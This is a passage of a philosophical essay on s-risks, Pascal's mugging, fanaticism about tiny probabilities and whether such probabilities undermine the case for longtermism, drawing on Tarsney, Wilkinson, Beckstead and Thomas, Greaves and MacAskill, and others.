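These ideas seem worth studying, but attempts to help could easily do harm. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, other AI systems would have a reason to threaten to cause it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) acknowledges that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and is sensibly developing ways to test whether its own projects would reduce s-risks or make them worse. This uncertainty is a reason not to take the donor's one-tenth reduction for granted.

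### Why suffering-focused writers don't favour extinction

Tomasik recommends making sure that any future in space would be good, without opposing people who want to go there. Althaus and Gloor likewise tell people worried about s-risks to cooperate closely with those who work on extinction risks. All three favor cooperation, even though a person who thinks survival is bad in expectation seems to have a reason to hope for extinction, or even to help it along.

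There are practical reasons for this. An attempt to cause extinction would almost certainly fail, and the survivors might build a crueller and less cooperative world. It would also discredit everyone who wants to reduce suffering. The person might simply be wrong about w, too, and extinction would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Althaus and Gloor add that people with other values have legitimate aims of their own, and that both groups can achieve more by working together. (The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) also cites an acausal reason to give weight to the values of agents elsewhere in the universe.)

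Cooperation still leaves many projects to work on. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for projects that reduce both risks, or reduce one without increasing the other. Global stability, for example, may improve both humanity's chances of survival and the quality of the future. Althaus and Gloor are less sure about disaster shelters, because a society rebuilt after a catastrophe might have worse values than ours. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, argues that we should generally take only those measures against extinction that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

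The practical reasons are very strong for real-world decisions, but they would not apply to a button that ended all life painlessly and with certainty. If w is 200 and only expected value matters, pressing the button is the better choice. Anyone who would refuse must either appeal to something besides expected value, such as a rule against killing, or accept that w might not be 200.

### Who works on this, and who stops

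The field is still small. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sought $400,000 to complete the center's 2026 budget. The center mostly researches ways to reduce conflict and encourage cooperation when powerful AI systems interact. According to the center, by the summer of 2026 this work consisted mainly of experiments on the "personas", or characters, that AI models adopt, and conceptual work on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. For example, two AI systems might agree in advance that if one threatens the other, it will threaten something much less terrible than mass suffering. Such an agreement is useful even to someone who cares mostly about extinction.

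In *New book on s-risks*, Baumann said he wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, an introduction to s-risks, primarily for longtermist effective altruists. Many of them have not made s-risks their priority. According to EA Forum's *S-risk*, 80,000 Hours in 2022 rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area", one that might rank among the top problems after more investigation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that efforts to prevent extinction are good in expectation on most consequentialist views, and that only a fairly strong focus on suffering would make space settlement look bad. A classical utilitarian who expects far more happiness than suffering can also decline to rank s-risks above extinction risks, though a small chance of a future much worse than extinction should still bother them.

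A simpler reason to stop is doubt that digital minds or space settlements will ever exist. A person-affecting view usually isn't a reason to stop, because it reduces the importance of preventing extinction but not of preventing future misery.

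## Should tiny probabilities of vast outcomes decide what we do?

Someone who doubts that digital minds or space settlements will ever exist can still give them a one-in-a-billion chance. That doubt is a reason to stop following the argument only if they reject the premise that expected value, with no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, is the right guide even when the probabilities are tiny. The best-known objection to this premise is a story about a mugger.

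### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for huge numbers, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But suppose the chance that it's true is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that chance by 3^^^^3 deaths still gives an expected death toll of practically 3^^^^3.

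Yudkowsky was considering an AI that assigns probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the rule that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's probability. A short program can describe an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would laugh at the mugger, but an AI that strictly followed the calculation would pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

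A commenter under the post objected that refusing to pay seems no more likely to cause deaths than paying, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, the possibilities would have to cancel almost perfectly, because any remaining difference would decide what to do.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will deliver whatever he promises at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days:

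- Keep the wallet: 1 day.
- Hand it over: 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days.

Pascal hands it over. Every number here is finite, so he can't escape by rejecting infinite values.

### What fanaticism claims

Philosophers call the view that leads Pascal to pay "fanaticism". Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it roughly like this:

For any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

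Anyone who ranks options by expected value and puts no limit on value has to accept this, because a chance ε of getting V has a higher expected value than a certain v whenever V is larger than v/ε. If v is a billion lives and ε is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, V has to exceed 10¹⁰⁹ lives.

Russell (2021) points out in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that fanaticism combines an idea about value with an idea about risk, and a person can reject either. He also describes a negative version, on which a certain loss can be better than a tiny chance of a much larger one. In his everyday example, Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday because there is a small chance she would give her grandfather COVID-19. Her sacrifice will probably achieve nothing, but it seems sensible. Fanaticism extends this reasoning to all chances, however small.

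### The devil's trades

Fanaticism is harder to dismiss because the alternatives also have problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999.

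| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 10,000 has swapped a certain year for a chance of about 1 in 22,000. (In the paper, the devil makes 50,000 trades and the chance falls below 1 in 10²¹.) There are only three ways out, even for someone who doesn't use expected value to make decisions.

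**Recklessness** means accepting every trade, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The St Petersburg game shows one problem with it. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the game saves 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit, so by that measure the game is better than saving any finite number of lives for certain. But the game always saves a finite number, so a reckless person knows before playing that, whatever the result, they will wish they could swap it for a new game. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are games like this for every reckless view, unless the view rejects the even more obvious principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. Reckless people will also tend to pursue any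 chance of an infinite payoff.

**Timidity** is the view that, at some point, no prize is large enough to justify a slightly lower chance of winning. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved raffle saves 10,000 if it works, but in 1% of the winning cases it saves only 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 in those same unlucky cases. Every change seems well worth making, but after 1,000 of them the raffle saves a vast number of people with probability 9.9% and otherwise nobody. A timid person must refuse some trades like the one from the first raffle to the last, and therefore must reject one of the improvements along the way.

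The last option is to **deny transitivity**, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. We could then say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. However, someone who actually preferred the first ticket to the last would pay the devil a little to swap back, and then start trading again. The devil could repeat this until they ran out of money. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour denying transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

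### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's criticism

Wilkinson chooses fanaticism. He distrusts the intuition against it because people are bad at handling small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a reason to be careful with our intuitions, but neglecting a 1% chance is very different from refusing to bet at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which may not be a mistake at all.

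He also argues that multiplying all the stakes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives is never better than certainly saving 1,000 people, however many lives it might save. If it can be better than certainly saving one person, multiplying the stakes by 1,000 reverses the ranking. If it's never better than even the smallest sure benefit, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial good at the higher one is better than any good at the lower one. This second result is harder to accept than the first. Someone who thinks value has a limit can accept the reversal, because larger stakes are closer to that limit.

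Wilkinson relies most on an argument about the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that historians know little about. Suppose we want the world's whole history to contain as much value as possible, and are very unsure how good life was there. We can add a small, certain benefit or take a tiny chance of an enormous one. The certain benefit helps history reach a given total only if history would otherwise fall just short. The gamble, if it succeeds, can make up a huge shortfall. When our uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some, so it seems clearly better. But people who reject fanaticism know that if they learned how good life there was, they would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever the answer. It seems irrational for them to choose the gamble now when any possible discovery would change their minds.

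Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument about distant galaxies. Imagine one option has a 50% chance of creating a million happy lives and the other has a 0.05% chance of creating ten. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that ten happy people will exist in a distant galaxy in exactly those cases where the first option would succeed. Counting everyone, the first option gives a 50% chance of 1,000,010 lives and the second gives a 50.05% chance of ten. This choice has the same form as one of the devil's trades, and a timid person must refuse some trade of this kind. They would then rank their options differently because of people whom neither option affects.

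Russell finds neither argument persuasive. The galaxy argument depends on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes which is better. Wilkinson's later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives a simple version of Russell's proof that separability leads to a contradiction. One option plays the St Petersburg game if a coin lands heads, and another plays it if the same coin lands tails. The options are equally good because they give the same chances of the same results. Now suppose a distant galaxy will gain the same number of lives as the heads option would create.

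| Total lives, by probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads here, heads in the galaxy | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Tails here, heads in the galaxy | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

The second row is clearly better because it has a 1/2 chance of two lives instead of none. So the galaxy does change the ranking, and separability is false, at least if the number of lives is all that matters. Russell argues that the general principle behind the Indus Valley argument also conflicts with fanaticism.

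Wilkinson accepts that the simple galaxy argument fails but thinks its premises can be repaired. One natural repair is to apply separability only to gambles with finitely many possible results, which rules out the St Petersburg game. Russell agrees that restricted principles can support fanaticism, but he does not know whether fanaticism is true and finds all the consistent views very strange. That seems the fairest conclusion. These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but they don't show that we must accept fanaticism.

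### How to refuse the mugger

The simplest method is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this partly on the grounds that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when our own lives are at stake, but replies that ethics is about how the whole world goes, and a great many people make such bets. His reply is convincing for chances of one in a million, but at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ we would need far more decision-makers than we have any evidence of.

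It is also hard to specify what a threshold should apply to. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different possible decades, each very improbable, so a threshold applied to each one separately could exclude them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the possible results from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, saving one life with a chance just above it beats saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a chance just below it. And a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough good can still outweigh any certain good, which is nearly as fanatical as having no threshold.

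Another method is to limit how much value an outcome can have. If no outcome can be worth more to Pascal than a quadrillion happy days, his 1 in 10 quadrillion chance is worth at most a tenth of a happy day, so he keeps his wallet. But a limit also affects choices with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a coin toss gives someone either 10¹⁰ happy years, which is already very close to their limit, or an hour of misery. They might refuse to increase the happy years to 10⁸⁰ if this added one second to the misery.

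Being fairly sure that value has a limit may not be enough to justify refusing the mugger either. Someone who weighs moral theories by expected value, as in Cotra's example, would still pay for a large enough prize if they thought there was even a 1% chance that value has no limit. Beckstead and Thomas see this as a possible objection to weighing theories this way. One alternative is to act only on the theory that seems most likely.

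Perhaps Pascal should instead have believed the mugger less as the promises grew. Early in the dialogue he does, giving a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times his money. His mistake is to give one fixed probability that the mugger will keep any promise, whatever its size. If the probability falls in proportion to the size of the promise, so that a promise a hundred times larger is a hundred times less likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

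In a comment two days after Yudkowsky's post, quoted in Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that people had been talking about giving a low prior probability (the probability before looking at the evidence) to situations with many victims. Yudkowsky had already raised a problem with a similar rule, which gives lower prior probabilities to hypotheses that require a lot of computation. Under that rule, the galaxies are probably tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

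A more plausible rule gives a lower probability to claims that one particular person can affect a vast number of others. But if the rule lowers the probability of a claim about 10³⁰ lives by a factor of 10³⁰, ordinary evidence could never make up the difference, and anyone who really had that much influence could never reasonably believe it. The rule works well against muggers, who can name any number they like, but less well when the number is based on astronomy.

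A person can also refuse the mugger without any theory. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), responding to Beckstead and Thomas in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, holds that we may sometimes violate formal decision theory without being irrational. This is a reasonable way to treat the mugger. The paradox remains, since anyone who compares the tickets at all still has to be reckless, timid or non-transitive somewhere, but a person can refuse the mugger without resolving it. In less absurd cases, it is harder to tell whether we should set the theory aside.

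### Is worry about AI Pascalian?

Critics sometimes compare work on AI risk to paying the mugger. This confuses the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that one person's work prevents it. AI researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10% for the chance of a catastrophe may be wrong, but they are far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes use the term for anything with high stakes, when it should also require a very small probability.

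The chance that one person makes the difference is much smaller. If 10,000 people together cut the risk by one percentage point, each accounts on average for:

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

This chance is still ten billion times the one Pascal gave the mugger. By Scott Alexander's arithmetic, it is worth thousands of present lives.

We accept chances like this in ordinary life. The EA Forum entry compares work on existential risk with voting. Suppose 10 million people vote in a two-party election, and every margin up to half a million votes either way is equally likely. One vote then has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result. Or suppose 1,000 engineers reduce the chance that a dam will fail from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Few people would call the engineers fanatics, even though each one's share of the reduction is slightly less than one in a million and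 almost certainly none of them will ever know whether the work prevented a disaster.

If each engineer ignored such a chance because it fell below a threshold, the town would not have a safe dam. So any threshold we use should apply to what the group can achieve, though it can be hard to say who belongs to the group.

The comparison has limits. Voters know that somebody will count their votes, and engineers can study dams that have failed, but nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the risk. Some of this research could increase the risk, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems. The average may also be misleading, because the first hundred researchers could achieve much more than the last hundred.

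If the 10,000 people cut the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points, each person lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. With 8.3 billion people alive, that saves 0.83 present lives in expectation. A $4,000 donation to bednets would do slightly more good than that person's contribution. Someone who continues anyway because 10³⁰ future lives are at stake is relying on the disputed premise. The case for AI safety becomes Pascalian if its defenders answer every lower estimate of their influence with a larger estimate of the stakes.

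### Atoms, nematodes and competing stakes

An exchange in November 2025 was about what happens when several vast but improbable stakes compete. *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, described how Vasco Grilo, who estimates how much good charities do, had changed his recommendations. Grilo first favoured a charity that helps shrimp. Then he included soil nematodes in his estimates. There are about a billion of these tiny worms for every human. He estimated that saving human lives reduces the number of nematodes, which is good if their lives are bad, so he ranked charities that save people above the shrimp charity. Later he suggested that including microorganisms strengthened the case for saving people.

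Bentham's Bulldog asked why anyone should stop there. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and at least one serious philosopher thinks atoms are conscious. If there is a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance that they are, and a conscious atom would matter a ten-billionth as much as a person, the Earth's atoms matter as much as 10³⁰ people in expectation. Or perhaps every group of neurons that could support consciousness by itself has its own mind. A human brain, with 86 billion neurons, might then contain around 2 to the power of 86 billion minds, and one elephant, which has more neurons than a person, would matter far more than all of humanity.

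These possibilities call for different actions, so Bentham's Bulldog proposed longtermism as a way to handle all of them, since our descendants should have better technology for promoting whatever turns out to matter most. In the comments, Jim Buhler replied that this only postpones the problem, because we don't know whether reducing extinction risk would be good or bad for atoms or hidden minds. Another commenter, titotal, added that many of these theories imply that human existence does more harm than good, which would make a large human future the worst outcome. The proposal also depends on future people both discovering what matters and caring about it.

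Grilo's own reply was that we can't invent a theory with astronomical stakes and then choose its probability separately. If welfare doubled with each extra neuron, a person with 1,000 more neurons than someone else would have about 10³⁰¹ times as much welfare while using almost exactly as much energy. Bentham's Bulldog asked why we should be 99.9999% confident that this theory is false.

Grilo answered with a calculation based on elasticity, the percentage by which welfare rises when the number of neurons rises by 1%. His best guess was 0.5, and he used a normal distribution, or bell curve, for his uncertainty. The doubling theory implies an elasticity in the hundreds even for a nematode, which has only 302 neurons. On Grilo's curve, an elasticity of 302 is less plausible than 0.5 by a factor of 1 followed by about 316,000 zeros.

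Grilo is right that the probability should depend on the stakes, but nearly all of those zeros come from his choice of curve. A Cauchy distribution with the same centre and a similar width gives much more probability to extreme values, making an elasticity of 302 only about 1.5 million times less plausible than one of 0.5. Switching to it takes the elephant's hidden minds from negligible to outweighing everything else. We have no observations that would let us choose between the curves so far from anything we have measured, which is a good reason not to let that choice decide where a donation goes.

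## Does ignoring tiny probabilities undo the case for longtermism?

Someone who ignores tiny probabilities to avoid paying the mugger may also have to give up strong longtermism. The largest estimates of future lives come mostly from unlikely futures in which humanity fills the galaxy or runs minds on computers. A donor who prefers AI safety to bednets only because of those futures, but ignores anything so unlikely, should fund bednets instead.

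How serious this is depends on how much of the case for longtermism comes from improbable futures. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* works this out for one choice, as part of a study of whether we can predictably affect the distant future.

### Tarsney's comparison

A philanthropist with $1 million could save about 333 people, at $3,000 each, by funding public health in poor countries. If each gains 30 years of healthy life, the total is about 10,000 years, which Tarsney calls one "valon". The philanthropist could instead try to reduce existential risk, for example by funding research on new pathogens. Tarsney counts only the benefits this would have more than 1,000 years from now, and asks whether they are worth more than one valon.

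He made most of his assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. Suppose all of humanity did nothing for the next thousand years except try to survive them, and this raised the chance of success by only one percentage point. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours of work, out of roughly 10¹⁶ hours that humanity will work in that time. Its share of the percentage point is:

(20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶) × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.

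Even if the money saves civilisation, later events can cancel the effect. A new catastrophe might destroy civilisation later. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved here or arrived from elsewhere and taken our place, and from then on our survival would make no difference. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. When r is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 37% after 10,000 years and 0.005% after 100,000.

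Meanwhile, the amount at stake may grow. Tarsney supposes that our descendants start settling other stars in 1,000 years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so in twice the time they reach eight times as many stars, until they leave the Milky Way and stars become much scarcer. Each star supports 300 million people on average, and Earth supports 6 billion. The value of the project is then:

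p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

p is the 1 in 50 trillion, vₑ is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth (600,000 valons), vₛ is the value of a year at one settled star (30,000 valons), and n(t) is the number of stars settled after t years. The integral runs from the start of settlement until the last stars burn out, about 100 trillion years from now.

Exponential decay eventually outweighs cubic growth, however slow the decay is, but this can take a long time. When r is 1 in 10,000, the expected value at stake each year rises for 30,000 years and then falls. As long as most of the value comes from settling the Milky Way, the total is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so if the cancelling events are ten times rarer, the project is about 10,000 times as valuable.

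Tarsney also modelled a civilisation that never settles other stars and lasts at most 500 million years. In this model, the value at stake each year stays constant.

| Cancelling events per year (r) | Value if humanity settles space (valons) | Value if it never does (valons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
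| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The project beats public health wherever the figure is above 1. With space settlement, r must be below about 1 in 7,400 per year, or roughly 1.3% per century. Without space settlement, r must be below about 1 in 80 million per year. That second limit is very demanding, since the chance that a new intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it.

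A longtermist can make the case without assuming space settlement by being more optimistic about how much the money reduces the risk. If $1 million lowered the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and a future civilisation in the solar system contained 100 times as much value as today's, the project would be the better option whenever r was below 0.6% per year.

### How much depends on unlikely futures

Nobody knows r, or whether anyone will ever settle another star. Tarsney therefore asked what follows if we give certain favourable possibilities at least a small probability:

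- 1 in 1,000 that humanity settles space;
- if it does, 1 in 1,000 that r is one in a million or lower;
- 1 in 100 that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster;
- 1 in a million that each star powers computers running enormous numbers of happy minds, worth at least 10²⁰ valons a year.

Space settlement and a low r are enough to make the project worth far more than public health. The probability of both is one in a million, and a millionth of 47 million valons is 47 valons. With all four possibilities, the project is worth at least 160 billion valons.

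An anonymous reviewer of the paper thought the probabilities of the fast travel and the computers might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney replied that this was overconfident, because both require only technology that looks feasible and motives we can understand. That seems right, but the answer depends on these probabilities, and the exchange shows that careful people can disagree enormously about them.

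The chance that the project achieves anything like this is extremely small. To get the 47 valons, the $1 million has to make the difference between survival and extinction, in a world where humanity also settles space and stays safe:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

That is 5,000 times smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger. Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust if we are willing to maximise expected value even when the probabilities are tiny, but that on some plausible views the case depends heavily on such probabilities.

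However, 1 in 50 trillion was a deliberately low guess about what money can do. Tarsney also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If early money does at least as much good as later money, $1 million lowers the risk by at least 1 in 10 million. A donor who believes this has little need to count future generations to favor reducing extinction risk. If the extinction would otherwise happen within the lifetimes of people now alive, $1 million saves 830 of them in expectation, compared with 333 through public health. The two projects would save the same number if $1 million lowered the risk by about 1 in 25 million.

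So the worry about fanaticism applies mostly to donors who think their money does much less than this but still want to spend it on reducing existential risk.

### Are the probabilities really tiny?

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to strong longtermism, according to Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper. The summary gives the example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. One of their replies is that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences, such as the ones Beckstead, Thomas and Wilkinson describe. It does, but Russell found that accepting fanaticism has strange consequences too, so the reply isn't decisive.

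A better reply is that 1 in 100,000 isn't tiny. Governments routinely spend money to cut risks of that size, and few people think they should stop. But an individual donor's chance of making a difference is much smaller. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, spending $1 billion lowers the probability of an asteroid strike this century by 1 in 120,000, so a $10,000 gift lowers it by only 1 in 12 billion. They expect small gifts to do at least their proportional share of good, because donors tend to fund the best projects first. That doesn't answer someone who ignores chances of 1 in 12 billion.

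That person could instead judge the whole movement's effect, as the town should judge the combined work of its dam engineers. If 10,000 equally effective donors act together, they are about 10,000 times as likely to prevent extinction as one of them alone, but humanity is no more likely to settle the galaxy afterwards. A person who ignores galactic futures because they are improbable should therefore go on ignoring them, however large the movement grows.

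### Treating small probabilities as zero

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, examined how "probability discounting", the policy of ignoring tiny probabilities when making decisions, affects longtermism. She said in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that someone who follows this policy should still be a longtermist. According to a *Summary* of her paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the policy protects us from the mugger without undermining longtermism, and she rejects three arguments to the contrary.

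The objection that existential catastrophes are too unlikely to consider is weak in the case of AI, given researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10%. A critic could also say that one person is too unlikely to make a difference, which is the dam engineers' problem again. The more serious objection is that the future looks much smaller once we ignore the unlikely scenarios in which it is vast.

How much smaller depends on the threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, while Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Even under Buffon's threshold, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of another 100 trillion lives on Earth has to count them. They add a trillion lives in expectation, 120 times the present population. So the case for longtermism can hold even if we ignore possible lives in other galaxies. The case is weaker for someone who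 agrees with Thorstad that the danger may never end. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years is below 1 in 10⁴³, which is small enough to ignore under either threshold.

A threshold can also give opposite answers about the same project. Tarsney's 1 in 50 trillion is 40 times Monton's threshold, so he would count it. But if we multiply it by the one-in-a-million chance that humanity settles space and stays safe, the result is 25,000 times smaller than the threshold, so he would ignore it. I don't see a principled reason to apply the threshold before multiplying rather than after. Until someone finds one, "ignore tiny probabilities" is not precise enough to settle whether to fund the project.

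### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney has developed another way to limit fanaticism, based on stochastic dominance, that doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

Suppose option A saves 10 lives if a fair coin lands heads and 30 if it lands tails, while option B saves 20 on heads and 10 on tails. B does better on heads. But both options are certain to save at least 10 and have a 50% chance of saving at least 20, and only A has any chance of saving 30. So A dominates, and it would be odd to prefer B. On Tarsney's view, we must never choose a dominated option, but when neither option dominates, we may depart from expected value and ignore small probabilities.

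This sounds as if it would almost always allow us to refuse a long shot. If a donor can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000, neither option dominates, because the certain option gives a better chance of saving at least one. However, this changes when we count everything else of value in the world and the donor is very unsure how much there is. In the table below, the donor's best estimate of that background value could easily be wrong by thousands of lives in either direction. (The likelihood of an error halves with every further 693 lives.)

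| Total value, compared with the best estimate of the background | Chance with the certain life | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 3,000 lives below | 97.51% | 97.53% |
| At least equal | 50.05% | 50.32% |
| At least 3,000 lives above | 2.49% | 2.53% |

The gamble is ahead at these levels and at every other, so it dominates, and the donor must take it.

As in Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley, only the gamble can make up a large shortfall, but here the reasoning has a limit. With this much uncertainty, a gamble with less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success can't dominate, however many lives it might save. Greater uncertainty about the background lowers that limit. For a 2 × 10⁻²⁰ chance to dominate 10,000 certain years of healthy life, uncertainty of the same shape would have to span roughly 5 × 10²³ years of healthy life. That is possible if we take seriously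 the chance that other galaxies contain vast civilisations.

In a note to the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney says that our background uncertainty is probably large enough that we must prioritise existential risk whenever doing so maximises expected value. He adds that other reasonable estimates could lead to the opposite conclusion, and calls such cases borderline. A donor's duty could therefore depend on how unsure they are about other galaxies. This is strange, and people who dislike it may prefer an arbitrary threshold.

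### Caution about bad outcomes

Greaves and MacAskill think that risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism, because the projects they recommend make catastrophes less likely. This is true if extinction is the worst thing that could happen, but as Pettigrew pointed out, it can fail if a long, miserable future is also possible.

It can take much less caution to change which project is best than to make extinction look attractive. In the earlier comparison, one project cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, and another cut the chance of a terrible future from 1% to 0.9%. When the terrible future was nine times as bad as the good one was good, each project raised expected value by 0.0090. If a donor gives bad outcomes extra weight, as before, by squaring the probability of each improvement on the worst outcome, the first project gains 0.0160 and the second gains 0.0177. A cautious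 longtermist would therefore choose the second project without giving up longtermism.

Separately, donors can be cautious about whether they personally make a difference. Someone who hates the thought of achieving nothing will prefer bednets to almost any work on existential risk. But a group of such people can do badly by their own standards. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 1,000. If all of them choose the certain life, they save 1,000 people. If all of them gamble, they save 10,000 on average, and the chance of saving more than 1,000 is above 99.9%. This objection is weaker for existential risk, where the donors' chances aren't independent. If civilisation was going to survive anyway, none of them makes a difference.

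### When we can't tell whether an effect is good or bad

The arguments so far assume that a donor can give a single probability to each possibility. For many projects aimed at the far future, that may be asking too much. Suppose a donor considers funding AI safety research that could also help companies build more capable systems. Reasonable estimates range from lowering the risk of extinction by 2 in a million to raising it by 1 in a million. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, the effect is somewhere between these two figures:

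- Most favourable estimate: 200 million lives gained.
- Least favourable estimate: 100 million lives lost.

The donor could average the estimates, but may have no good reason to choose any particular weights. People who use imprecise probabilities keep the whole range, and judge one option better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. By this standard, the research is neither better nor worse than buying bednets. The two aren't equally good either, because adding one more saved life to either option would not make it better than the other.

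The same reasoning can block the mugging. The mugger may be telling the truth, but some equally powerful being may punish people who give in to threats. If our range includes probabilities that favour paying and others that favour refusing, we aren't required to pay. Larger promises don't help the mugger, because they make both possibilities matter more.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range of estimates would undermine their argument. To make AI safety look worse than bednets, they combine three assumptions: only 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% risk of catastrophe from AI, and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that risk. Spending on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with about 0.025 for bednets. They think no reasonable range includes this combination, but they are more confident that nobody should adopt it as a single best guess.

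This is a good answer to someone who thinks the benefit might be too small, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks the project might do harm. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to insist that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. But a critic who uses imprecise probabilities needs only one reasonable estimate in the range that makes the harm larger than the benefit. Such an estimate is harder to find for a telescope that detects asteroids than for research that might speed up AI.

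Applied strictly, though, imprecise probabilities also rule out ordinary advice. Bednets save a few hundred lives per million dollars, but they also affect population growth, politics and who is born for centuries afterward. If we can't say whether those later effects are good or bad, we can't say that buying bednets is better than burning the money.

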